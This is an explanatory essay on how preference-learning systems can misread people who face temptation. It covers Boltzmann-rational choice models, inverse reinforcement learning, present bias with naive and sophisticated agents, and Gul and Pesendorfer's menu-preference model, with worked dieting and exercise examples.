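# Inferring preferences from people who face temptation and commitment problems

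## Why choices are poor evidence when people are tempted

Preference inference means working out what people value from what they do. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all study the problem, and much everyday software depends on preference inference. A social network, for example, selects stories and advertisements for its users based on their past behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose, more or less, what they value most.

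Temptation breaks that assumption. A person may spend all day wanting a light dinner and then order a burger. They may also avoid restaurants that serve burgers because they expect to order one. To serve such a person well, a system will often need to learn their *target preference*, which is what they would want when not under temptation. The burgers they order are poor evidence of that preference.

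### Inferring preferences from choices

Economists represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Nobody observes these numbers directly, so economists infer preferences from choices using the principle of revealed preference: if a person could have had either of two things and took the first, the first has at least as much utility for that person. Milli (2022) points out in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* that researchers usually treat what people consume as the ground truth about what they prefer, and that such data are easy to get because recommender platforms hold enormous records of it.

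Computer scientists came to the same idea while working on a practical problem. The designers of a self-driving car cannot easily write down how it should trade off keeping its distance from other cars, obeying the speed limit and reaching its destination, but they can record people driving. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward function that best explains these demonstrations. A reward function scores whole courses of action (trajectories), much as a utility function scores options. Another method is to show a person two trajectories and ask which is better.

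Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations and comparisons are both choices from a set. In a comparison, the set contains the two trajectories on display, while in a demonstration it implicitly contains every trajectory the person could have shown. In their example, a robot must cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, their answer may show that they dislike walking on the rug, but it carries no information about the goal. A demonstration rules out more reward functions, because the person also passed over all the paths that end somewhere else. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have done nothing. The robot can therefore infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do.

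Milli calls the underlying assumption *reward-rational choice*. Under this assumption, the person picks from an explicit or implicit set of options and approximately maximises the reward the system is trying to learn. Because the assumption is used to interpret many kinds of feedback, a flaw in it affects all of them.

The word "approximately" usually stands for one formula. The probability that a person picks option x from a set A is

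P(x | A) = exp(k · utility(x)) / Σ exp(k · utility(y)),

where the sum runs over every option y in A. The coefficient k measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At k = 0 they choose at random, and as k grows without limit they always take the best. The literature calls this model Boltzmann rationality or softmax. (Jeon and colleagues write β for k, but β has another meaning in work on present bias.) To infer preferences, the system starts with a prior belief over possible utility functions and multiplies the probability of each by the probability that it gives to the observed choices.

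Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for choosing this formula. Suppose an observer knows only how far, on average, a person falls short of the best available reward. Of all the patterns of choice that fit, the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the least further information about how the person errs. That makes it a reasonable default for someone whose errors have no particular direction. But with two options and any positive k, the formula always gives the better option a probability above one half, so it cannot represent someone who mistakenly gives in to temptation on most occasions.

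### Random and systematic error

A dieter chooses between a salad and a burger every evening and eats the burger on 80% of evenings. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds between two options equals k times their difference in utility. The odds of a burger are 4 to 1, so with k = 1 the observer concludes that the dieter values the burger more than the salad by ln 4, or about 1.39.

Suppose that this dieter, on reflection, values the salad 1.39 more than the burger but gives in to a craving on most evenings. A second dieter has the same reflective values and no cravings, but eats the burger on 20% of evenings because of the occasional carelessness the formula describes. The table shows the approximate 95% range that an observer would calculate for the utility of the burger minus that of the salad. The correct value for both dieters is −1.39.

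| Evenings observed | Careless dieter (burger on 20%) | Dieter with cravings (burger on 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −2.37 to −0.41 | 0.41 to 2.37 |
| 100 | −1.88 to −0.90 | 0.90 to 1.88 |
| 400 | −1.63 to −1.14 | 1.14 to 1.63 |
| 2,500 | −1.48 to −1.29 | 1.29 to 1.48 |

More data bring the observer closer to the truth about the careless dieter, but for the dieter with cravings the range narrows just as fast around the wrong number. The observer also becomes confident quickly. If an observer considers only two possibilities, that the burger is better by 1.39 or that the salad is, and starts out thinking them equally likely, each burger multiplies the odds in favor of the burger by four and each salad divides them by four. Eight burgers in ten evenings give odds of 4,096 to 1 that the burger is better, and sixteen in twenty give almost 17 million to 1.

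Changing k changes the size of the estimated difference, which is 2.77 if k is 0.5 and 0.69 if k is 2, but the burger comes out ahead for every positive k.

Experiments with simulated people support the same conclusion. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gave simulated people various biases and compared three ways of inferring their rewards: with k fixed at 1, with k fitted to the person, and with the true model of the bias. Fitting k was useful in general, but for an optimism bias it did about as well as leaving k at 1, and the loss grew as the bias moved the person further from Boltzmann rationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality damaged inference much more than the biases themselves changed it when the system knew about them. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead on a grid walks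 to a nearby reward because the other reward is beyond their horizon. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. Both papers used small artificial environments and biases that the researchers wrote in themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how often real systems go wrong, or by how much.

Skalse and Abate have studied the same worry mathematically. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the error to stay below a chosen threshold. They hold that none of the standard models, including Boltzmann rationality, captures how human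 preferences relate to behaviour.

Testing the formula's predictions will not expose the problem either. The formula fits the dieter with cravings well, and an observer who uses it will predict how often the dieter eats burgers next week about as accurately as anyone could. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model may predict the smoking and still fail to identify what the person values. Milli proves more generally that, of two models of a person, the one that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring the person's objective.

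### Choosing a menu, then choosing from it

If evening choices mislead, earlier ones may be more informative. Milli's main example is a dieter choosing between two restaurants of the same chain, identical except that one serves no dessert. The dieter knows that chocolate cake will be hard to resist once they can smell it, so they pick the restaurant without dessert.

Milli treats this as a decision in two stages. First, the dieter, thinking calmly at home, chooses a *menu*, the set of options they will later choose from. Then, at the table, they make their *consumption choice* by taking something from that menu. A person's *menu preference* is their ranking of menus before temptation sets in.

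An ordinary utility maximiser has no reason to avoid a menu because it includes dessert. They value a menu exactly as much as the best item on it, so an extra item can never make it worse. If they don't want cake, they can leave it. Someone who strictly prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that includes all the same items shows a *preference for commitment*, which their consumption choices alone don't reveal.

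Some institutions deliberately separate the two stages. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) mentions a corporate dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30 and served only what had been ordered, so that people chose soon after breakfast, when food tempted them least. Those orders would probably be better evidence of how the staff wanted to eat than receipts from an open buffet.

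A system that ignores the first stage can do harm while trying to help. In another of Milli's examples, a dieter hides biscuits at the back of a cabinet but sometimes gives in and eats some. A household robot that assumes reward-rational choice counts each lapse as evidence that the person wants biscuits, so it might move them to the kitchen table to make them easier to reach. Hiding the biscuits was also a choice, and it suggested that the person wanted to avoid eating them, but putting something desirable out of reach makes little sense under the robot's assumption. The error may also reinforce itself. Biscuits on the table are harder to resist, so the robot is likely to see the person eat more of them and become more confident that the person wants them.

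### Where the question came from

Economists noticed long ago that people pay to restrain themselves. Ainslie (2012), in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, recalls Alfred Marshall's observation that poor people preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts, although keeping a larger stock at home would have been cheaper. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the first formal theory. He asked whether people who are free to reconsider a plan will keep to it, and found that in general they will not, even if everything they expected comes true, because of how they discount the future. They can either precommit, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them, or consider only plans that they will actually follow. Strotz himself precommitted by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest. Schelling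 later described self-control as a contest between two selves who take turns in command. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built on earlier work by David Kreps and moved the question from plans to menus. Their model does not require a person's preferences to change over time. Machine learning researchers took up the subject late. Evans and colleagues wrote programs that infer a person's values and biases together, and Milli was, to her knowledge, the first to study how a learner could recover the menu preferences in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

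### Temptation, ignorance and changes of taste

People can drop a plan without having given in to temptation. They like different foods at breakfast and dinner, and want company at one hour and quiet at another. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) distinguishes these ordinary changes of mood from temptation. Normally, a person who decides in the morning about the evening wants their evening preferences to prevail, but in a case of temptation they want to overrule them.

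Schelling gives the example of two travellers booking hotel rooms, who both know they will want to watch the late film. One makes sure that the room has a television. The other, for that same reason, asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Schelling says of the second case, "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences." Their requests at the front desk reveal this difference, but viewing records would not, because both travellers would watch the film if their rooms had a working television.

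The same test detects a lasting change of taste. A dieter who has stopped caring about the diet will choose the burger in the morning as well as in the evening. Those choices are good evidence of what the dieter now prefers, and a system that attributed them all to temptation would make the opposite mistake of assuming the dieter still has the old preference.

Temptation also differs from ignorance. Someone who orders a dish without knowing what is in it may choose differently once they find out, but the dieter with cravings already knows what a burger is. Strotz said explicitly that the reversals he studied come neither from an unexpected change of taste nor from new knowledge about the future. Uncertainty also tends to make people prefer larger menus, because someone who does not know what they will want has a reason to keep their options open. Strotz thought this explained why people do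 not precommit more often. So asking for a smaller menu is fairly strong evidence of temptation, while not asking for one is weak evidence against it.

An observer may be unable to tell which explanation is right. Evans and colleagues describe a walker who takes a longer route to a vegetarian café, avoiding a doughnut shop. The walker may be avoiding temptation. But if the longer route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, the walker may have set out for noodles without knowing it was closed, then gone on to the café. The path is the same in both cases. Schelling's test is also limited because it relies on foresight. A traveller who does not expect the film to keep them up will make no special request at the desk, even if they regret the night afterwards.

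## Present bias and the difference between naive and sophisticated people

Whether a traveller asks for a room without a television depends on how strongly immediate rewards will tempt them that evening and on whether they foresee that temptation. The most widely used economic model of self-control problems assigns a number to each of these two factors. It builds on discounting, which means that people give less weight to an outcome the longer they have to wait for it.

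### Three ways of discounting the future

A discount function D(t) gives the weight that a person puts today on utility they will receive in t days, with D(0) = 1. Economists mainly use three:

- Exponential: D(t) = δ^t, where the discount factor δ (delta) is at most 1.
- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. (It has nothing to do with the k in the Boltzmann formula.)
- Quasi-hyperbolic, or β-δ: D(t) = βδ^t for every day after today, where β (beta) is at most 1.

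The β-δ model discounts everything after today by the same extra factor, β, on top of ordinary discounting. This factor represents *present bias*, the extra weight people give to whatever happens now. The lower β is, the stronger the bias. When β = 1, there is no bias and the model reduces to exponential discounting.

Whether a person keeps to their plans depends on how much they mind waiting one more day, and on whether that changes as the date gets closer. The table shows what fraction of a reward's weight remains when it arrives a day later.

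| Discount function | From today to tomorrow | From tomorrow to the day after | From day 10 to day 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.5, δ = 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An exponential discounter multiplies a reward's weight by the same fraction, δ, for each extra day of delay. As two options come closer, their weights grow by the same factor, so the person keeps preferring the same one. Cheung (2024), in an encyclopedia entry on discounting, calls this time consistency and points out that it holds for both very impatient and fairly patient exponential discounters. No other discount function has this property, because if each extra day multiplies the weight by the same δ, the weight after t days must be δ^t.

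The other two kinds of discounter are patient about distant delays but impatient about immediate ones, so they may change their minds when a distant delay becomes immediate.

### A plan to exercise

Suppose that exercise lowers a person's utility by 6 units on the day they do it and raises it by 8 the day after, while staying at home leaves it unchanged. The person has β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

The day before, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so β halves both. Exercise is worth 0.5 · (−6 + 8) = +1, so the person plans to exercise. On the day itself, the cost is immediate, so β halves only the benefit. Exercise is now worth −6 + 0.5 · 8 = −2, and the person drops the plan, although neither the cost nor the benefit has changed. Economists call this a preference reversal.

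An exponential discounter would never plan to exercise and then not go. They value exercise at −6 + 8δ on the day and at δ times that amount the day before, so the two values always have the same sign. If δ is above 0.75, they plan to go and then go, and if it is below 0.75, they never plan to.

A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 also drops the plan, but earlier. Three days ahead, exercise is worth −6/4 + 8/5 = +0.1. By the day before, its value has fallen to −6/2 + 8/3, or about −0.33, and on the day it is −2. This difference matters when trying to learn a person's target preference by asking in advance. In the β-δ model with δ = 1, asking the evening before works as well as asking a month before, because β shrinks all future outcomes equally and so doesn't change their ranking. Under hyperbolic discounting, the person may already prefer to skip exercise by the evening before.

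### What people expect of themselves

Economists use β̂ ("beta-hat") for the β that a person with present bias expects to have later. A *sophisticated* person knows their own β and expects it to apply in future, so β̂ = β. A *naive* person thinks that from tomorrow they will have no present bias, so β̂ = 1. A *partially naive* person expects some bias but less than they will have, so β̂ lies between β and 1.

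In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) model people with present bias as taking, at each moment, the action that is best given their present preferences and what they believe they will do later. That action can be found by backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back to the first.

In the exercise example, the person makes the last decision on the day of the exercise. They go only if −6 + 8β is at least 0, which requires a β of at least 0.75. Since β is 0.5, all three types stay at home. Their beliefs make no difference because they have no later decision to predict.

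The day before, the two people use different values of β̂ to predict that decision. The naive person expects to value exercise at −6 + 8 = +2, so they are sure they will go and see no reason to pay a friend to drag them to the gym. The sophisticated person correctly expects to value exercise at −2 and stay at home, which is worth 0. The day before, they value being dragged to the gym at +1, so they would pay the friend up to 1 to do it.

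How much a partially naive person would pay depends on which side of the same threshold their β̂ falls. With a β̂ of 0.6, they expect a value of −1.2, foresee that they will stay at home, and would pay up to 1, like the sophisticated person. With a β̂ of 0.9, they expect +1.2 and would pay nothing. An observer who sees someone pay 1 therefore cannot tell whether that person is sophisticated or partially naive.

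The price understates how much the exercise is worth to the person, who would value it at +2 without present bias. They will pay only 1 the day before because the fee is immediate, while the gains come later and are halved. If the friend collected the fee on the day of exercise instead, the person would agree in advance to pay up to 2, because they would halve the fee as well.

### Costs now and rewards now

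Foresight affects behaviour even when the person is offered no way to commit. Suppose they have to exercise exactly once by Wednesday. The session brings a disutility of 6 on Monday, 9 on Tuesday or 14 on Wednesday, and always a benefit of 8 the day after. They also have a voucher for one dinner, which gives immediate enjoyment worth 6 on Monday, 9 on Tuesday or 14 on Wednesday. As before, β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

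| Person | When they exercise | When they use the voucher |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Monday (cost 6) | Wednesday (worth 14) |
| Naive | Wednesday (cost 14) | Tuesday (worth 9) |
| Sophisticated | Monday (cost 6) | Monday (worth 6) |

On Monday, the naive person compares exercising now, worth −2, with exercising on Tuesday, worth 0.5 · (−9 + 8) = −0.5. They put it off, certain that they will exercise the next day. On Tuesday, exercising immediately is worth −5 and exercising on Wednesday is worth −3, so they put it off again and end up exercising on Wednesday, the worst of the three days. The sophisticated person foresees the second delay, so on Monday they compare exercising now, worth −2, with exercising on Wednesday, worth −3, and exercise on Monday.

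In the dinner example, foresight makes the sophisticated person worse off. On Monday, the naive person expects to wait for Wednesday's dinner, which is worth 7 to them now, compared with 6 for eating that night. They skip Monday's dinner but give in on Tuesday. The sophisticated person knows on Monday that they would give in on Tuesday, and Tuesday's dinner is worth only 4.5 to them now, so they eat on Monday and get the worst of the three dinners.

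O'Donoghue and Rabin found that, in general, naive people put off tasks with immediate costs and take immediate rewards too soon. Sophisticated people put off such tasks less, but take rewards even sooner. When costs are immediate, even a small present bias can severely harm naive people, but not sophisticated ones. The reverse is true when rewards are immediate.

The two people with the voucher have the same β and value the dinners identically, but an observer who ignored their beliefs about their own future choices would conclude that the sophisticated one was more impatient or cared less about good food. To infer preferences from a sequence of actions, the observer has to estimate what the person expects to do later as well as what they want.

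### Other reasons for dropping a plan

Some people are impatient but have no present bias. On the day, such a person with a δ of 0.5 values exercise at −6 + 0.5 · 8 = −2, exactly as the present-biased person does, and also stays at home. But the day before, they valued it at −3 + 2 = −1, so they never planned to go. A record of the two people's plans would therefore distinguish them, but a record of their gym visits would not. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of university lecture slides, lists promises that an exponential discounter would never make, such as "Next month, I'll quit smoking." Sending the steadily impatient person to the gym would go against what they want at every date.

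People also drop plans because circumstances change. Suppose a person without present bias plans to exercise, then wakes up with a cold that raises the effort of exercising from 6 to 9. Exercise is now worth −1, so they sensibly stay in bed. We can't tell from one dropped plan whether the cause was a surprise like this or present bias, but a long record may help. Surprises should sometimes also lead the person to exercise on a day when they had meant to rest, whereas present bias always pushes towards whatever is pleasant now. This test assumes that people's expectations are right on average. Someone who always underestimates how busy they will be will also keep dropping plans to exercise, even without present bias.

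Poor foresight is harder to rule out. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe people who are perfectly patient but cannot see the future clearly. Such a person estimates the value of a future event by imagining it. The result is right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with distance. Because they know that their imagination is unreliable, they combine what they imagine with what events of that kind are usually worth. If the usual value is 0 and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, their average estimate of an event t days away is

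true value / (1 + αt),

where α is the variance of the noise for a delay of one day divided by the variance of the true values. This is the hyperbolic discount function, with α in place of k, although the person does not discount at all.

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the idea with a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it will do 4 units of harm, and swerving now would do 2. Most potholes do only about 1, and this one is hard to make out, so the average driver estimates the harm at 1.3 and drives on. This choice results from the low estimate and isn't evidence that the driver doesn't care about the next few seconds.

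With α = 1, the exercise example gives the same result as it did for the hyperbolic discounter. Three days ahead, the average forecaster estimates that exercise is worth +0.1. On the day, they see the cost of 6 clearly but still estimate the benefit at only 4, so they stay at home. They have reversed their preference without any struggle over self-control. They also would not have paid to bind themselves, because they expect to know more later and would rather decide then.

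A reversal alone therefore does not prove temptation, and neither does a good statistical fit. Gabaix and Laibson show that an analyst who believes these people discount the future, and fits a standard choice model to their decisions, will recover the hyperbolic function exactly. The same problem arises with the dieter whose burger choices fit the Boltzmann formula well.

Schelling's test only partly helps here, because neither the forecaster nor a naive person with strong present bias wants to be bound. Better information distinguishes the two. Once the forecaster learns that exercise will bring 8, they value it at +2 and go. The present-biased person already knew that and still values it at −2. The two also need different kinds of help. The forecaster needs a more accurate view of the future, which a system that restricted their options would not provide.

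It is unclear how much real impatience comes from poor foresight. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but discounted very little when researchers presented a similar choice as foraging. They also cite evidence that people choose more patiently when they have longer to think. Both findings fit their model, but neither rules out present bias, and Gabaix and Laibson expect poor foresight and present bias to coexist.

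### How strong present bias is

To estimate β, researchers often ask people to divide a reward or a chore between an earlier and a later date, at several exchange rates. If people choose more of the reward or less of the chore for the earlier date when that date is today than when it is in the future, their β is below 1.

The reward was usually money, which makes for a poor test of present bias. The model is about when people consume things, and someone who receives $20 today need not spend it today. People who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates, however tempted they are to consume now. People may also choose the earlier payment because they do not trust the experimenter to pay later.

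Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided these problems by studying choices about work. Over seven weeks, students at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows in the game Tetris. In the first week they divided tasks between the second and third weeks, and in the second week, when some of the work was due immediately, they divided them again. Everyone who finished received $100 at the end, so their choices affected only when they worked. They also did some of each task before every decision, so they knew how tedious it was, which makes poor foresight a less likely explanation for any change in their choices.

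Participants assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date when they decided a week ahead and 24.1 when they decided on the day, a fall of about 9%. The corresponding β was 0.89. When participants divided cash payments instead, β was between 0.97 and 0.99, close to no bias. Participants with present bias over work were more likely to accept an offer to commit to their earlier choices, as the model predicts for people who are at least partly sophisticated.

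*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combines 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles in which people divided rewards between dates. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) covers 62 papers, including some that used other methods. The same team extended this to 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025).

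| Source | β for money | β for other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.97–0.99 | 0.89 (work) |
| Imai and colleagues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.88–0.91 (work) |
| Cheung and colleagues (2021) | 0.82 | 0.66 (food, work and health) |
| Cheung and colleagues (2025) | 0.94 | 0.75 (all non-monetary) |

All four found more bias for other rewards than for money. They agree less about the size of the bias, partly because researchers may be more likely to report a result when it shows present bias. Correcting for this selective reporting raises Cheung and colleagues' 2021 estimate of β for money from 0.82 to 0.87, and their 2025 estimate of 0.94 already includes a correction. For non-monetary rewards, the 2025 analysis found no sign of selective reporting, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 0.86. Imai and colleagues' evidence of bias is less certain for work. Two of their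 corrections give a β of 0.90 and 0.93, but a third gives 0.99, which they could not distinguish from no bias.

The person in the exercise example, with a β of 0.5, is therefore far more biased than the average participant. With a β of 0.75 they would be indifferent about going on the day, and with a β of 0.89 they would go. A person with a β of 0.75 abandons a plan only if the later benefit exceeds the immediate cost by less than a third. For a β of 0.89, the threshold is about an eighth. If these averages are right, present bias will mislead an observer mainly about decisions where the cost and benefit are close.

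The averages may understate the bias people face in daily life, because in most of these experiments the immediate reward was not quite immediate or not quite certain. Imai and colleagues found stronger bias over money when participants received the "immediate" payment before leaving the session than when it arrived later that day. They also mention an experiment in which a delay of a few hours greatly reduced present bias, which fits Schelling's example of a corporate dining room where staff ordered lunch at 9:30. Augenblick and colleagues carried out only one of each participant's many decisions, so any single choice would probably have no effect. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had workers divide up to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate, as it is with a burger on the table. This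 is a single, recent experiment, however.

Results also depend on who participates. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022) studied 697 high-school students from low-income families in China and found strong present bias for both money and food. In the working-paper version, students took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on the earlier date when they chose on that date than when they chose in advance. People with little money and no easy way to borrow may treat cash much as others treat food, so the weak present bias for money found among American students may not apply to them.

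The average β is also a poor estimate of any one person's β. In the Berkeley study, individual estimates of β for work had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.20. About a quarter of participants had estimates close to 1, and 56% had estimates below 0.99. Some of that spread is measurement error, since each person made a limited number of choices, but a system that gave everyone the average β would correct some people for a bias they don't have and correct others too little. The system would also need an estimate of β̂, which these allocations do not reveal. Researchers have to infer it from people's predictions about themselves or their willingness to restrict their own future choices.

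## The cost of temptation: preferences over menus

The sophisticated person in the exercise example pays a friend to drag them to the gym because they expect to stay at home otherwise. People may also pay to avoid temptations that they expect to resist. A dieter who is sure of ordering the salad may still prefer a restaurant without burgers, because resisting a burger is unpleasant. The β-δ model leaves this out because it values a menu only by what the person will choose from it, so options they will turn down make no difference. Gul and Pesendorfer built a model in which temptation can make people worse off whether they give in or resist.

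### Giving in and resisting

Write A ≽ B if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, A ≻ B if they strictly prefer A, and A ~ B if they are indifferent. A menu with a single item, such as {salad}, commits the person to that item. Suppose that a dieter prefers {salad} to {burger}. Their ranking of the menu with both dishes shows what they expect to happen at the table:

- {salad} ~ {salad, burger} ≻ {burger}: the burger does not tempt them.
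- {salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ~ {burger}: they expect to give in. Having the salad available is worth nothing to them because they will not eat it.
- {salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ≻ {burger}: they expect to eat the salad, but resisting the burger will cost them something.

Gul and Pesendorfer use "self-control" only for the last pattern. Other economists had often used the term for commitment, but a person commits at the first stage and exercises self-control at the second.

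### The value of a menu

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, each item x has a commitment utility c(x), which is its value when it is the only item on the menu, and a temptation utility t(x), which measures how strongly it pulls on the person at the table. (They write u for c and v for t. Here t no longer stands for time.) The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [c(x) + t(x)] − max t(y),

where x and y each range over all the items in A. The first term picks out the item that the person will choose, which is the one with the highest consumption utility, u = c + t. The second term picks out the most tempting item. If the menu has only one item, the two t terms cancel and leave c.

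The same formula can be rearranged as

U(A) = max [c(x) − (max t(y) − t(x))].

The part in round brackets is the self-control cost of choosing x, which is the difference in temptation between the most tempting item and x. This cost is zero when the person chooses the most tempting item.

Dean (2022), in *Preference for Commitment*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the model with three dishes:

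| Dish | c | t | u = c + t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 5 |

These numbers give every possible menu a value:

| Menu | The dieter eats | Self-control cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | Salad | 0 | 4 |
| {salad, fish} | Salad | 1 | 3 |
| {fish} | Fish | 0 | 2 |
| Any menu with the burger | Burger | 0 | 1 |

The dieter resists the fish because the salad's advantage in c (2) exceeds the fish's advantage in t (1). The burger's advantage in t is 4, so resisting it would reduce the value of eating the salad to 0. The dieter gives in because eating the burger has a value of 1.

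Taking the burger off {salad, burger} makes the dieter better off by 3 and changes what they eat. Taking the fish off {salad, fish} makes them better off by 1, but a record of their meals would not show this gain because they eat the salad either way.

### The axioms

Nobody can observe c and t, but we can ask people to rank menus. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a person's menu preference fits their formula exactly when it satisfies four axioms. The axioms apply to menus whose items are lotteries, such as a dish that is salad with probability 0.5 and fish otherwise. A lottery's c and t are the probability-weighted averages of its outcomes' c and t.

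- Order: the person can compare any two menus, and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if a series of menus approaches A, and the person likes each of them at least as much as B, then A ≽ B. The same holds with the preferences reversed.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for any menu C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Set betweenness: if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A∪B ≽ B, where A∪B is the menu with all the items from both.

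The mixture pA + (1 − p)C is a menu of lotteries, each giving one item from A with probability p and one item from C otherwise. If A and C have two items each, the mixture has four lotteries, one for each pairing. Picking a lottery means choosing an item from each menu before knowing which of the two items you will get.

Gul and Pesendorfer justify independence in two steps. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, since C is equally likely in both. They then assume that the person is indifferent between choosing before the coin lands and choosing after.

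The set betweenness axiom allows for temptation. For an ordinary utility maximiser, A ≽ B implies A ~ A∪B, because adding worse items changes nothing. Set betweenness also allows the extra items to do harm. It follows from assuming that an item the person does not choose can never make them better off, and that only the most tempting item on a menu does harm.

To see why, suppose the person would choose an item in A from the combined menu A∪B, and the most tempting item is in B. Then A is at least as good as A∪B, because it offers the same choice with no more temptation. A∪B is at least as good as B, because it offers everything in B with the same level of temptation. In the example, {salad} is worth 4, {fish} is worth 2 and {salad, fish} falls between them at 3.

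Another consequence is that every finite menu is exactly as good to a person as a menu of at most two of its items, the one they will choose and the one that tempts them most. An observer who knew how a person ranked all the pairs from a list of fifty dishes could therefore work out how they ranked the longer menus.

### From menus to meals

The four axioms describe only the first stage, so they do not guarantee that the person will maximise u when choosing from the menu. To connect the stages, Gul and Pesendorfer extended preferences to pairs made up of a menu and the item taken from it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that nobody can observe some of these preferences. If a person would choose the salad from a menu, no choice can reveal whether they would rather take the fish or the burger from that same menu.

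Dean connects the stages with an axiom called sophistication. If adding an item makes a menu strictly better, the person must go on to choose that item. People who underestimate temptation violate this axiom, and commitment can then harm them. In an example adapted from Dean, our dieter expects the burger to have a t of 4, but it will be 8. A friend offers to fine them for eating it, which would lower the burger's c and t by 2 each. The dieter expects the fined burger to have a u of −1 + 2 = 1, below the salad's 4, so they expect to eat the salad. They value {salad, burger} at 4 − 2 = 2 with the fine and 1 without it, so they accept. At the table, the fined burger has a u of −1 + 6 = 5. They eat it, pay the fine and end up with −1, when they would have had 1 without the fine.

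In ranking the two arrangements, the dieter sincerely reports what they expect, but an observer would be wrong to treat the ranking as a forecast of what they would eat.

### What lotteries add

Without lotteries, we can infer little about how large c and t are from the order in which a person ranks menus. A second dieter might have c values of 10 for the salad, 2 for the fish and 1 for the burger, and t values of 0, 1 and 20. This dieter values {salad} at 10, {salad, fish} at 9, {fish} at 2 and every menu with the burger at 1. Both dieters rank all seven menus in the same order, but resisting the fish uses up half of what the first dieter gains by eating salad instead of fish, and only an eighth of what the second gains.

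We can tell the two dieters apart by asking each to compare the menu {salad, fish} with committing to a lottery that gives salad with some probability and fish otherwise. The first dieter finds them equally good when the chance of salad is 1/2, because ½ · 4 + ½ · 2 = 3. For the second, that chance is 7/8.

Lotteries also measure temptations that the person cannot resist. In the first dieter's case, the burger's t could be any number above 3 without changing the value of any of the seven menus, because the dieter would still give in. But the dieter can resist a dish that is fish with probability 0.9 and a burger with probability 0.1, since its t is only 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 4 = 1.3. The dieter values a menu of salad and this dish at 4 − 1.3 = 2.7. If the burger's t were 10 instead of 4, the menu's value would be 2.1. Gul and Pesendorfer's proof recovers t in the same way, by mixing a small probability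 of each item into a temptation that the person resists.

With lotteries, an observer can identify c and t almost completely, provided that the person sometimes exercises self-control and that c and t are not just rescaled versions of each other. Only their common unit and the zero point of each remain arbitrary. Without lotteries, the observer can be certain of much less. *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) describes a later model by Gul and Pesendorfer that does not use lotteries. In that model, the value of a menu is some function of the highest u and the highest t on it, but the function need not be a subtraction.

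These questions are hard to answer in practice. For the one about the weakened burger, the dieter has to imagine how hard it would be to turn down a dish that has a one-in-ten chance of being a burger.

### Strotz's model as a limit

In Strotz's earlier model, people never exercise self-control. At the second stage they choose the most tempting item, using c only to break ties. The value of a menu is therefore the c of its most tempting item.

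Gul and Pesendorfer's model approaches this as temptation grows. Multiply every t in the example by a number m:

| m | {salad, fish} | {salad, burger} |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Eats salad, worth 4 | Eats salad, worth 4 |
| 0.5 | Eats salad, worth 3.5 | Eats salad, worth 2 |
| 1 | Eats salad, worth 3 | Eats burger, worth 1 |
| 3 | Eats fish, worth 2 | Eats burger, worth 1 |

At m = 0 the dieter is an ordinary utility maximiser. At m = 3 they give in to every temptation and, on these menus, behave exactly as Strotz's model predicts.

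Dean points out that the β-δ model also belongs to this class. In the exercise example, the person values having the choice at 0 the day before, the same as if staying at home were the only option.

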